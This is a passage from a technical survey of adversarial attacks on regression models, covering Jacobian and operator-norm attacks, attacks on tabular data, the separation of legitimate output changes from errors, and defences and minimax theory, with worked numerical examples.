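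$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-y|=|f(x)-y|+\varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

If the model above already overestimates by 0.2, an $L_2$ budget of 0.1 raises the error to 0.7. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) uses the squared error, which here rises from 0.04 to 0.49. For a linear model, the input affects only the sign of the best perturbation, because the perturbation has to push the output away from $y$.

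In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the attack's advantage over random signs grows with the number of inputs. If all $d$ weights equal $m$, an $L_\infty$ attack shifts the output by $\varepsilon m d$. With random signs, the shift is a sum of $d$ independent terms, each $+\varepsilon m$ or $-\varepsilon m$. Its variance is $\varepsilon^2m^2d$, so its typical size is $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$, which is smaller than the attack's shift by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Similarly, Fawzi et al. (2018) proved in *Analysis of Classifiers' Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$.

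In general, the advantage over random signs is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, so unequal weights reduce it. The ratio is 2 for four equal weights but only 1.03 for the weights $(100,1,1,1)$. In the second case, the first input determines nearly the whole shift, and a random sign moves that input just as far as a chosen one.

### Several outputs

A network that colours a photograph outputs a number for each colour value of each pixel, so the attacker has to decide which combination of outputs to move. Balda and colleagues start from the squared error and replace $f(x+\delta)$ with its linear approximation $f(x)+J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at $x$. This gives

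$$\|f(x)-y\|_2^2+2\,(f(x)-y)^\top J\delta+\|J\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The first term doesn't depend on the perturbation, and substituting the prediction $f(x)$ for the unknown $y$ removes the second. What remains is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \|J\delta\|_2 .$$

The solution is $\varepsilon$ times the operator norm of $J$, which is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector when the input is measured in $L_p$ and the output in $L_2$. How hard it is to find depends on $p$. Take a model with two inputs, two outputs and the Jacobian

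$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

again with a budget of 0.1. Each column lists the effects of one input on both outputs.

**With an $L_2$ budget**, the allowed perturbations fill a circle, which $J$ turns into an ellipse. The best perturbation is the one that lands at the end of the ellipse's long axis. Its direction is the top right singular vector of $J$, or equivalently the eigenvector of $J^\top J$ with the largest eigenvalue. Here

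$$J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 45 in the direction $(1,1)$ and eigenvalue 5 in the direction $(1,-1)$. The stretch is the square root of the eigenvalue. The perturbation $(0.071,\,0.071)$ therefore shifts the output by about 0.67, while the equally long $(0.071,\,-0.071)$ shifts it by only 0.22.

**With an $L_1$ budget**, the attacker should put the whole perturbation on the input whose column is longest. Splitting it across inputs can't produce a larger shift, because the length of a sum of columns is at most the sum of their lengths. Both columns here have length 5, so perturbing either input gives a shift of 0.50. For a grey-scale image, this is a single-pixel attack.

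**With an $L_\infty$ budget**, the best perturbation lies at a corner of the allowed box, where every input changes by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. The attacker therefore chooses a sign for each column of the Jacobian to make the sum of the signed columns as long as possible, which *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010) calls the longest vector problem. Equal signs give an output change of $(0.3,\,0.9)$, which has length 0.95, while opposite signs give a change of length 0.32.

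With two inputs there are only two cases to compare, since reversing every sign leaves the length unchanged. With 784 inputs there are $2^{783}$, or about $10^{236}$. The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance efficiently unless P equals NP. *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023) traces this result to Rohn, who proved it for outputs measured in $L_1$, and to Steinberg, who extended it to a family of norms that includes this one. A theorem in *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (2018) implies that guaranteeing an answer within any factor below about 1.25 of the maximum is also NP-hard. Semidefinite programming, a general method of convex optimisation, gives a good approximation, but according to Balda and colleagues its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs, so twice as many inputs would take 64 times as long.

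They use a greedy method instead. It sorts the columns from longest to shortest, gives the first a plus sign, and then gives each later column the sign that makes it point along the sum so far. In the example, the two columns have a dot product of 20, so both get a plus sign and the method finds the maximum. But for the columns $(10,0)$, $(1,9)$ and $(6,-6)$, it misses the maximum. It chooses three plus signs, which give a sum of length 17.3, while a minus sign on the second column would give 21.2. Each column adds at least its own squared length to the squared length of the sum, so the greedy perturbation is never worse than the root-mean-square result of random signs.

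The measure of the output also affects the difficulty. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, list the operator norm for the usual combinations:

| Input budget | Output in $L_1$ | Output in $L_2$ | Output in $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | largest $L_1$ norm of a column | largest $L_2$ norm of a column | largest absolute entry |
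| $L_2$ | NP-hard | largest singular value | largest $L_2$ norm of a row |
| $L_\infty$ | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest $L_1$ norm of a row |

Every entry in the last column is easy to compute because an attacker who wants to move any one output as far as possible can treat each output as a separate model. Each row of $J$ is one output's gradient, and the row's dual norm determines the largest shift in that output. In the example, the second row has an $L_1$ norm of 9, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 can shift the second output by 0.9.

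Some attacks on classifiers still use singular vectors. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, combine several of them to put chosen classes at the top of a classifier's ranking in a chosen order. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2025), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, use the Jacobians of a network's hidden layers to look for singular vectors with few non-zero entries.

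### When the gradient is zero

Computing singular vectors directly requires the whole Jacobian. Balda and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, for colour images of 680 × 480 pixels. It has 979,200 inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian has almost a trillion entries. A gradient of the loss is only as long as the input, so an attacker would prefer to follow the gradient of

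$$L(\delta)=\|f(x+\delta)-y\|_2^2 ,\qquad \nabla L(0)=2J^\top\big(f(x)-y\big).$$

If $f(x)$ stands in for the unknown $y$, the loss is the squared distance from the model's own prediction at the clean input. This loss is smallest at the clean input, so its gradient there is exactly zero and an FGSM step leaves the input unchanged. A careless evaluator could mistake this for robustness.

With a single output there is an easy way out: follow the gradient of the output itself, once upwards and once downwards, and keep the larger shift. A vector of outputs has no such obvious pair of directions. Balda and colleagues therefore compute the gradient at a random nearby point $x+r$, a technique they call dithering. At that point the output differs from $f(x)$ by about $Jr$, so

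$$\nabla L(r)\approx 2J^\top J r .$$

The dominant eigenvector of $J^\top J$ can be found by power iteration, a standard method that repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. Multiplying by $J^\top J$ stretches each singular direction by the square of its singular value. In the two-input example, the factors are 45 for $(1,1)$ and 5 for $(1,-1)$, so each multiplication increases the component along $(1,1)$ ninefold relative to the other. Starting from $(1,0)$, one multiplication gives $(25,20)$ and another gives $(1025,1000)$, which points almost along $(1,1)$. Rescaled to a length of 0.1, these three vectors shift the output by 0.500, 0.667 and 0.671. The method converges slowly if the two largest singular values are nearly equal, but a mixture of the two directions is then nearly as effective as the best one.

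Models that output a probability distribution have the same problem. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) looks for the perturbation that most changes a classifier's output distribution, as measured by a divergence such as KL. The divergence is zero at the clean input and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero. The method instead uses the divergence's matrix of second derivatives, and approximates its dominant eigenvector by power iteration from a random starting direction. One iteration was enough for good results when the perturbations were used for training. Power iteration would fail if the starting direction were exactly perpendicular to the dominant eigenvector, but this almost never happens when the direction is random.

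The sign of the dominant eigenvector is arbitrary, so the perturbation can be either $+\delta$ or $-\delta$. In a linear approximation, the two shift the output equally far in opposite directions. The network is nonlinear, however, so one of them usually has a larger effect. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore evaluates both and keeps the one with the larger divergence.

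Roth and colleagues proved that gradient ascent and power iteration coincide under certain conditions in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. If the whole perturbation budget fits inside one region and the step size tends to infinity, projected gradient ascent on the change in the output is the same as a power method for the corresponding operator norm. The projection keeps even an infinitely long step within the budget, so only the step's direction matters. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they found that perturbations lined up strongly with the top singular vectors and less with the lower-ranked ones. They note that a single gradient step is generally a poor approximation to the top vector.

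For an $L_\infty$ budget, power iteration takes the sign of each entry after multiplying by $J^\top J$, and it can get stuck below the maximum shift. In the example, the starting point $r=(0.01,\,-0.009)$ leads to the corner $(0.1,\,-0.1)$. The gradient there has the same signs as the corner, so the attack stays at a shift of 0.32, a third of the maximum. If both entries of $r$ are uniformly random, this happens for one start in ten. Trying several random starts reduces the risk. *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* notes that this kind of power method, which Boyd proposed in 1974, has no rigorous guarantee for arbitrary matrices.

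None of this requires storing the Jacobian. Running the model at $x+r$ and subtracting $f(x)$ gives approximately $Jr$, and backpropagating that difference multiplies it by $J^\top$. Memory has to hold only vectors the size of the input and output, plus the network's intermediate values. (The output must be a differentiable function of the input, so a model that forecasts by drawing random samples needs an extra step.)

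### The iterative algorithm

Balda and colleagues combine the closed forms with the random offset. The attacker chooses a number of steps $T$, a budget $\varepsilon$ and a size $\tilde\varepsilon_t$ for the random offset at each step. The perturbation starts at $\delta_1=0$, and for $t=1,\dots,T$ the attacker does the following:

1. Draw a random offset $r_t$ of size at most $\tilde\varepsilon_t$ and compute the gradient $g_t=\nabla L(\delta_t+r_t)$.
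2. Find the step $s_t$ that maximises $g_t^\top s$ among all steps with $\|s\|_p\le\varepsilon/T$. For $L_\infty$ this is $(\varepsilon/T)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$. For $L_2$ it is $(\varepsilon/T)\,g_t/\|g_t\|_2$. For $L_1$ the attacker changes only the input with the largest absolute gradient, by $\varepsilon/T$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Set $\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+s_t$.

The result is $\delta_{T+1}$. (The published listing returns $\delta_T$, which leaves out the last step and would give no perturbation at all for $T=1$, so this must be a misprint.)

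In the example with $T=2$ and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, an offset of $(0.01,\,-0.005)$ gives a gradient proportional to $(0.15,\,0.075)$. Both entries are positive, so the first step is $(0.05,\,0.05)$. If the next offset is small, the second step is the same, and the attack reaches the best corner, $(0.1,\,0.1)$. The offset only determines where the attacker measures the gradient and is not part of the perturbation. After the first step, the output has usually moved away from $f(x)$, so the gradient is nonzero and the offset is no longer essential.

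The algorithm also needs no projection, because $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$ can't add up to more than $\varepsilon$. But a wrong step uses up part of the budget. If the gradient with respect to one pixel is positive for the first half of the steps and negative for the second half, the pixel ends where it started. PGD can take longer steps and clip them, so it is better able to correct an early mistake.

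A small change to step 2 limits the attack to a few pixels. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, so the attacker adds up the three absolute gradients for each pixel and changes only the pixel with the largest sum, by up to $\varepsilon$ in each colour. Repeating this $T$ times, without using any pixel twice, gives an attack on $T$ pixels.

Balda and colleagues did not find an iterative version of the singular-vector attack. The attack relies on $f(x)-y$ being zero, which stops being true once the input has moved. The squared error then includes the term they had dropped, and the simple closed forms no longer apply.

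### Autoencoders and image colouring

Balda and colleagues tested the attacks on three networks. The first is an autoencoder for handwritten digits that compresses an image by 96%, from 784 numbers to about 31. The second compresses CIFAR-10 images by 50%, and the third colours grey-scale photographs. They measured damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the output, which compares the mean squared error with the square of the maximum pixel value. A drop of 10 decibels in PSNR means a tenfold increase in squared error. They averaged each result over 20 random images.

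The colouring network was the most fragile. Linearising repeatedly instead of once lowered the output's PSNR by a further 10 dB or more, so the extra steps increased the squared error at least tenfold. This difference indicates how nonlinear the network is within the perturbation budget, since on an exactly linear model more steps could only help by improving the perturbation's direction. In the example image, the original and perturbed inputs look nearly identical.

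Repeated linearisation helped less on the digits, where one-shot attacks based on the full Jacobian were competitive with it. In the published example, the autoencoder removed random noise from a digit but not the adversarial perturbation. The bottleneck explains at least part of this. Everything the decoder receives passes through about 31 numbers, so to first order at most about 31 independent directions in the 784-dimensional input can affect the output. On average, only 4% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in those directions, but an attacker can put the whole perturbation there.

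The CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood changes to a single pixel. An attack on 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, damaged the output considerably more than random changes to the same number of pixels. The legend of the corresponding plot in Balda's 2019 thesis lists 1 and 10 pixels, so the number of pixels is uncertain. Balda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are somewhat robust and that other regression networks may not be. This conclusion is tentative because they compared the autoencoders with only one other kind of regression network, a single colouring network.

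The thesis adds an attack on YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs. Balda treats YOLO's task as regression because the positions and sizes of the boxes are continuous, and reports that the perturbations severely degraded the network's performance. But the loss in this experiment also counts wrong object labels, so it doesn't show how far the boxes moved.

### Attacking tables of data

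Pixels all have the same units and range, but the columns of a table do not. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, adapted the Jacobian attack to such data. Their budget is

$$\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is typically the covariance matrix of the inputs. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, this measures each change in standard deviations of its feature. Suppose the two inputs of $f(x)=3x_1+4x_2$ have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Per standard deviation, the weights are 30 and 4, so the attack mostly changes $x_1$ even though its weight is smaller. A full covariance matrix also makes it cheaper to change features together if they usually vary together, such as a house's floor area and its number of rooms.

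The attacker first linearises the model and uses the closed form for the chosen norms, with $J\Sigma^{1/2}$ in place of $J$. Gupta and colleagues cover the six combinations in the table above that are not NP-hard. The attacker then runs the real model on the few candidates that the closed form does not decide between, always including both signs, and keeps the one whose output is furthest from the true answer. Refining the result with projected gradient steps improved it only marginally.

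They tested it on three public data sets and one industrial one. The networks predicted a power plant's electrical output from 4 features, a red wine's quality score from 11, the age of an abalone (a shellfish) from 8, and a flight's arrival time from 14, including speed, distance and an initial estimate. The flight data had 739,891 test examples. These are the average absolute errors and shifts for an $L_2$ budget of 0.1:

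| Data set | Error before | Shift from Gaussian noise | Shift from attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.0064 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 | 0.0103 |
| Red wine | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Abalone | 1.68 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 2.40 |
| Flights | 0.0092 | 0.0026 | 0.0118 | 0.0209 |

For a linear model, the error under attack is exactly the error before the attack plus the shift, by the lemma from *Robust Linear Regression*. In all four rows, this sum is within 2% of the measured error under attack. The networks were therefore close to linear over this budget, which also explains why the extra gradient steps achieved so little. Nguyen and Raff likewise found that FGSM did nearly as well as PGD on small networks. Random noise barely changed the average error because it moves predictions towards the truth about as often as away from it.

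On the abalone data, the attack shifted the output 14 times as far as noise did, which is suspiciously large. The abalone network has about ten inputs once the categorical feature is encoded, and for a linear model with that many inputs, the best perturbation should shift the output only about four times as far as random noise of the same length. Curvature is unlikely to explain the difference, because doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 doubled the shift from the attack and roughly doubled the shift from noise. The covariance weighting is a more likely explanation. An abalone's measurements rise and fall together, and a budget that penalizes such joint changes less would have allowed the attack a longer perturbation than the noise.

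Gupta and colleagues also compared norms on the flight data. With a budget of 0.1, the average shift was 0.0095 for $L_1$, 0.0118 for $L_2$ and 0.022 for $L_\infty$. If the network is nearly linear, these shifts are the budget times the (weighted) gradient's largest absolute entry, its Euclidean length and the sum of its absolute entries, respectively. The largest entry would then be about 80% of the gradient's length, so a single input would dominate the typical prediction. That fits the finding that the $L_\infty$ attack did only 2.2 times as well as random signs, which reached 0.0099 with the same budget.

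Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with spectral normalisation, which caps the largest singular value of each layer and so limits that of the whole Jacobian. With a budget of 0.1, the shift fell from 0.12 to 0.017 on the wine data but hardly changed on the power plant data (0.0040 to 0.0039). They don't give the retrained networks' ordinary errors, which matters because a network can also become stable by responding too little to its inputs, and one that always predicted the average wine score would have a shift of zero.

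An attacker may be able to change only some of the features, and a changed category, such as a different airline in the flight data, would be easy to notice. Before solving the linearised problem, Gupta and colleagues mask out the features that must stay unchanged. Solving the full problem first and then deleting the forbidden changes leaves part of the budget unused. With the two-input Jacobian from earlier and an $L_2$ budget of 0.1, suppose the attacker may change only the first input. Deleting the second entry of the best full perturbation leaves $(0.071,\,0)$, which shifts the output by 0.35. The masked attack uses the whole budget on the first input and shifts the output by 0.50.

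When they attacked only the continuous features of the abalone and flight data, the shift stayed practically the same, so they conclude that the categorical features had little effect. On the power plant data, leaving out one of the four features reduced the shift from 0.0040 to 0.0034. On the wine data, attacking only 8 of the 11 features increased the shift slightly, from 0.12 to 0.13. This can't happen if both attacks find the true maximum, since the full attack could leave the other three features unchanged. The difference must come from the linear approximation, from choosing the sign by distance from the true score, or from variation between runs.

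There is still little research on attacks against tabular regression models. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that classification attacks could in theory be adapted to regression by changing the objective function, but that theory and evaluation methods for regression were still missing. It suggests that data sets for regression models are scarcer, that attacks on them are less common, and that classification is simpler to study.

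## Telling a wrong output from a correct change in output

When an attack on the flight-arrival model changes an aircraft's speed, the predicted arrival time moves. A faster aircraft really does arrive earlier, though, so part of the movement may be correct. Attacks on image classifiers rarely raise this problem. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after a faint perturbation, so if the original label was right, a different one is wrong. In regression the true answer usually moves with the input, and a changed output is not yet an error. (The same goes for weather forecasts, likelihoods and posterior distributions, which all ought to respond to their inputs.)

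### From a large shift to a faulty model

Let $f^*$ be the true function, which gives the right answer for every input. Someone who concludes from an attack that a model $f$ is faulty relies on four premises:

1. A perturbation $\delta$ within a small budget moves the output far.
2. The true answer hardly moves, so $f^*(x+\delta)\approx f^*(x)$.
3. The model was about right before the attack, so $f(x)\approx f^*(x)$.
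4. The model is supposed to handle inputs like $x+\delta$.

The attack itself establishes only that the output moved. Balda and colleagues, who use the prediction $f(x)$ in place of the unknown $y$, assume both that the true answer doesn't change and that the model starts out right. Under these assumptions, a large change in output means that the model gives a badly wrong answer to a question it should be able to answer. The model's starting accuracy matters less than it seems. If the output moves by 10 while the true answer stays the same, the signed error also changes by 10, so the model must be off by at least 5 at one of the two inputs.

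Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, separate the two parts of a shift. With $e(x)=f(x)-f^*(x)$ for the model's error,

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\big[f^*(x+\delta)-f^*(x)\big]+\big[e(x+\delta)-e(x)\big].$$

Suppose changing an input by 0.1 changes a model's output by 5. If the true function has a slope of 50 there, the correct output also changes by 5, so the model's response is right, and if its output had stayed the same, its error would have changed by 5. If the true function is flat there, the whole change in output is a change in error. If the correct output is zero everywhere, the model's output at the new point equals its error, so there is no need to check its output before the attack.

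What the attacker changes also matters. If a seller understates a house's distance from the station, only the description changes, so the house's true value stays the same, however steeply prices fall with distance. But even a perfect valuation model would overvalue the house, because its input is false. An evaluator should compare the output with $f^*(x)$ to measure the damage from the lie, and with $f^*(x+\delta)$ to test the model.

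Few data sets allow the second comparison, because nobody knows the right answer at the perturbed input. Huang and colleagues could compute it. Their networks take a whole function as input, such as the starting temperature along a rod, and output the solution of a differential equation, which a conventional solver can also find. They attacked an ordinary network of this kind with 40 steps of PGD and divided each response by the size of the perturbation. With a budget of 0.05, they found:

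| Equation | True response | Network's response | Change in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.113 | 9.64 | 9.63 |
| Poisson | 0.0084 | 9.72 | 9.71 |
| Burgers | 0.328 | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| Helmholtz | 0.0143 | 0.0140 | 0.0035 |

For the Poisson equation, which relates a source such as a load to the shape it produces, the network's output changed more than 1,100 times as much as the exact solution. Its error rose from 7% of the solution's size to 791%. The attack could make the source jagged, which has little effect on the exact solution because a source $\sin(n\pi x)$ produces a solution $(n\pi)^2$ times smaller. The network was trained only on cubic polynomials, sampled at 100 points. These span only 4 of the 100 input dimensions, so training hardly constrained the network's response in the other 96. The output is certainly wrong, but whether the network is faulty depends on whether its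 users will ever give it a jagged source.

For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, the perturbations were mixtures of the same ten sine waves as the training functions. The network's response was about as large as the true one but had the wrong shape, so the error still changed by a quarter of the true response. The network was also inaccurate from the start, with an error of 33% before the attack and 35% after it. An evaluator who looked only at how much the attack changed the error would have missed most of the problem.

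In the same equation, a slight change in the driving force greatly changes the true wave near resonance. The exact local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change near a given input, rises from 0.031 to 0.528 as the equation approaches resonance. A defence that suppressed output changes would make the model wrong there. Huang and colleagues instead penalise changes in how badly the output violates the equation. Their network's constant near resonance was 0.514, only slightly closer to the exact value than the 0.506 reached by ordinary adversarial training.

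Their attack searches for outputs far from the true value at the original input, so it rewards correct changes in output as well as errors. They also computed the perturbations only on the ordinary network and reused them on the others, so the other networks' worst cases could be much worse than the reported figures.

### An allowance for legitimate change

Nguyen and Raff did not have the true function, so their attacks maximise the squared error against the recorded answer. They acknowledge in a footnote that this assumes the perturbation hasn't meaningfully changed the true response. They call the assumption "not absolutely true" but adopt it for simplicity. In their defence, they give more weight to the possibility that the true response has changed.

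They see adversarial attacks as a likely symptom of numerical instability, meaning that training has settled on a function whose output changes too much when its input changes slightly. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* later adopted this view. Earlier defences had penalised the size of the gradient, which makes sense for a classifier, whose answer should not change at all. In regression, such a penalty can further flatten a model that is already less steep than the true function. Ideally, a penalty would apply only where the model's output changes more than $f^*$ does.

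Since $f^*$ is unknown, Nguyen and Raff estimate the legitimate change from the training data. For each example $x_i$ they find its nearest neighbour $x_i^{(1)}$ and use the difference between the two recorded answers as an allowance. They then draw random perturbations $\Delta$ from a ball whose radius is $\beta$ times the distance to the neighbour. With $\Delta y=f(x_i)-f(x_i+\Delta)$, the penalty is

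$$\Omega_i=\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\Big[(\Delta y)^2\cdot\mathbf 1\big[\,|\Delta y|>|y_i-y_i^{(1)}|\,\big]\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the usual squared error plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. If two neighbouring districts have median house prices of 20 and 23, the allowance is 3. A random perturbation that moves the model's output by 2 costs nothing, and one that moves it by 4 costs 16.

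The allowance is a rough estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. A single limit for the whole function would have to accommodate its steepest part, leaving the flat parts unprotected. But the estimate rests on only two recorded answers, so the allowance is too large where the true function is flat and the records are noisy, and zero where two neighbours happen to have equal answers. It is also the same for every perturbation in the ball, whether tiny or large enough to reach the neighbour. Nguyen and Raff note that such local limits are hard to estimate, particularly for unusual inputs.

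They tested the defence on networks with one hidden layer. Besides the Boston housing, CT and malware data, they used 2,215 US communities, with the number of murders in 1995 as the target, and a simulated ship's engine, with the wear of its compressor and its turbine as two separate targets. PGD took ten steps of 0.025 within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. They chose the settings of each defence to minimise the error under attack and averaged over six training runs. These are the mean squared errors:

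| Data set | No defence: before | No defence: under PGD | Defence: before | Defence: under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Crime | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| CT slices | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
| Ship compressor | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Ship turbine | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

The defence worked most clearly on the Boston data. Prices are in thousands of dollars, so the attack raised the undefended model's typical error from about $3,800 to $7,000. With the defence, the error under attack was only $5,000, and ordinary accuracy was almost unchanged. On the CT data, the defence also helped under attack, but it raised the ordinary error by half. The difference on the turbine data is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

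On the crime data, the sevenfold improvement under attack that Nguyen and Raff report reflects a better fit rather than better protection. The undefended model's error was already 7.3 times the defended model's without any attack, and PGD raised it by only 9%, compared with 14% for the defended model. A model trained with the pseudo-Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does, had an error of 295 without an attack and 354 under attack. This suggests that a few communities with very many murders had spoiled the original fit.

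The malware data set was the exception. The best single defence there was a penalty on the gradient, which reduced the error under attack to 0.157. Cross-validation had set this penalty at 29 times the strength recommended in the standard theory. When Nguyen and Raff combined all three defences on this data set, the attack raised the error only from 0.181 to 0.194, largely because the model had stopped responding usefully to its input. Its error without an attack was nearly three times that of the undefended model.

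They then tested two explanations of why the attacks work. The first was that attacks do more damage simply because some target values are large. Damage did tend to grow with the target value, but not consistently. On the crime data, the damage to two of the defended models did not change while the target varied a hundredfold, and on the CT data it jumped at a target value of about 27. The second was that models are fragile where training examples are sparse. However, damage showed no clear relation to the distance to the nearest neighbour, and on the ship data the most successful attacks occurred only in dense regions.

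Nguyen and Raff conclude that numerical instability is the best current explanation. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and the explanation nearly restates the finding, since instability means that small changes in input cause large changes in output. Neither test addresses whether the true function is itself steep. If it is, some of the measured damage would not be error.

### The error that no estimator can avoid

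Statistical theory can say how much of the damage any model would suffer. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* considers an estimator $\hat f$ fitted to $n$ clean but noisy examples, $Y_i=f^*(X_i)+\xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is the noise. Its adversarial risk, here for squared error, is

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f,f^*)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\big(\hat f(X')-f^*(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

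The average is over training sets and new inputs $X$. With a budget of zero, this is the ordinary estimation error.

The adversarial risk compares the output at the perturbed input with the true value at the original input. This is appropriate when a seller lies about a house, but it is a poor test of whether a model has learned the true function $f^*$. Suppose $f^*$ is a sine wave between −1 and 1 whose wavelength is shorter than the perturbation budget. If a model reproduces $f^*$ exactly, the attacker can always reach a peak or a trough, and the adversarial risk is about 2.8, compared with 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero.

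The minimax risk is the lowest risk that any estimator can guarantee, whichever function in a given class turns out to be the true one. The class here contains functions of smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta\le1$, the output changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power $\beta$, and for larger $\beta$ the derivatives must be smooth too. With $d$ inputs, the minimax risk is, up to constant factors,

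$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The term with $n$ is the classical rate without an attack. The term with $\varepsilon$ is the square of how much the true function can change within the attack budget, and more data doesn't reduce it. For example, if the owners of two houses worth £500,000 and £520,000 submit the same false description, the model has to give both houses the same valuation, so it will be off by at least £10,000 for one of them, however much data it was trained on.

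The rate therefore does split into estimation error plus movement of the true function. The split comes from inserting $f^*(X')$ between the output and the original truth:

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f,f^*)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{X'}\big(\hat f(X')-f^*(X')\big)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{X'}\big(f^*(X')-f^*(X)\big)^2 .$$

This is an upper bound, not an exact division, and its first term is the largest estimation error within the attacker's reach rather than the ordinary estimation error. An estimator could be badly wrong at isolated points spaced so closely that the attacker can always reach one within the budget. Because these points have no volume, they would not affect the ordinary risk, but they would keep the adversarial risk from ever shrinking. The paper constructs an estimator that avoids such failures by fitting polynomials over neighbourhoods at least as wide as the budget, and proves that it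 achieves the minimax rate. The change in the true value is unavoidable only for the least favourable functions in the class, since a constant function doesn't change at all.

Small attacks leave the convergence rate unchanged. If constants are ignored and each input runs from 0 to 1, then with one input, $\beta=1$ and 1,000 examples, the error added by the attack equals the ordinary error at a budget of 0.1. With ten inputs, the two are equal at a budget of 0.56, because the ordinary error is larger and only a strong attack adds much to it.

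### The cost of fitting the training data exactly

Large neural networks often reproduce their training data almost perfectly, including the noise. This need not hurt ordinary regression, because some estimators fit every example exactly and still achieve the classical convergence rate. These estimators follow a good estimate except in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points, where they jump to the recorded answers. Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that an attacker can exploit these jumps.

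They consider all estimators that come within a tolerance $\tau$ of every training answer. The minimax rate for this group has an additional term:

$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-\tau\big)_+^2\,dx ,$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if positive and zero otherwise. The attacker moves the input to the noisiest training point within reach, where the model has to reproduce most of the noise. This damage is a real fault of the estimator. At that training point the truth is $f^*(X_i)$, and an exact fit is wrong by the full $\xi_i$, so movement of the true function can't excuse the output.

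How much this raises the risk depends on the tolerance and on $n\varepsilon^d$, which is roughly the number of training points within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. A tolerance above a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$ does not change the rate, because the estimator can then ignore nearly all the noise. If the tolerance is at most a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation, the extra risk is proportional to $n\varepsilon^d$ when $n\varepsilon^d$ is small. Once $n\varepsilon^d$ reaches about one, the risk no longer shrinks as more data are added. When $n\varepsilon^d$ is large, the risk grows like $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$, and eventually a model that always outputs zero does better.

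At a fixed budget, a larger training set puts more noisy points within reach, so more data can make such an estimator more fragile. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. More input dimensions have the opposite effect because they spread the points out.

Their simulations agree with this, using curves fitted to noisy data on the interval from −2 to 2 and medians over 100 repetitions. For the function $x^3-x$ with 80 examples, a budget of 0.05 raised the adversarial loss of a smooth local polynomial from 0.072 to 0.158, and that of an exact fit, which passes through every training point, from 0.093 to 0.827. The true function would have a loss of about 0.055 at this budget because its output changes with the input. That change could explain much of the smooth estimator's increase but little of the exact fit's. In another case, with a budget of 0.1, raising the number of examples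 from 80 to 300 reduced the smooth estimator's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 and increased the exact fit's from 1.233 to 2.246.

Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attack rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The attack could change each feature by up to a tenth of its range, which is enough to change a car's real fuel economy. But the cars and this limit were the same at both epochs, so the increase must come from the network. The size of the increase is uncertain because the later figure has a standard error of 1.2. The error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and the ordinary error at epoch 30, which suggests stopping training earlier when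 robustness matters.

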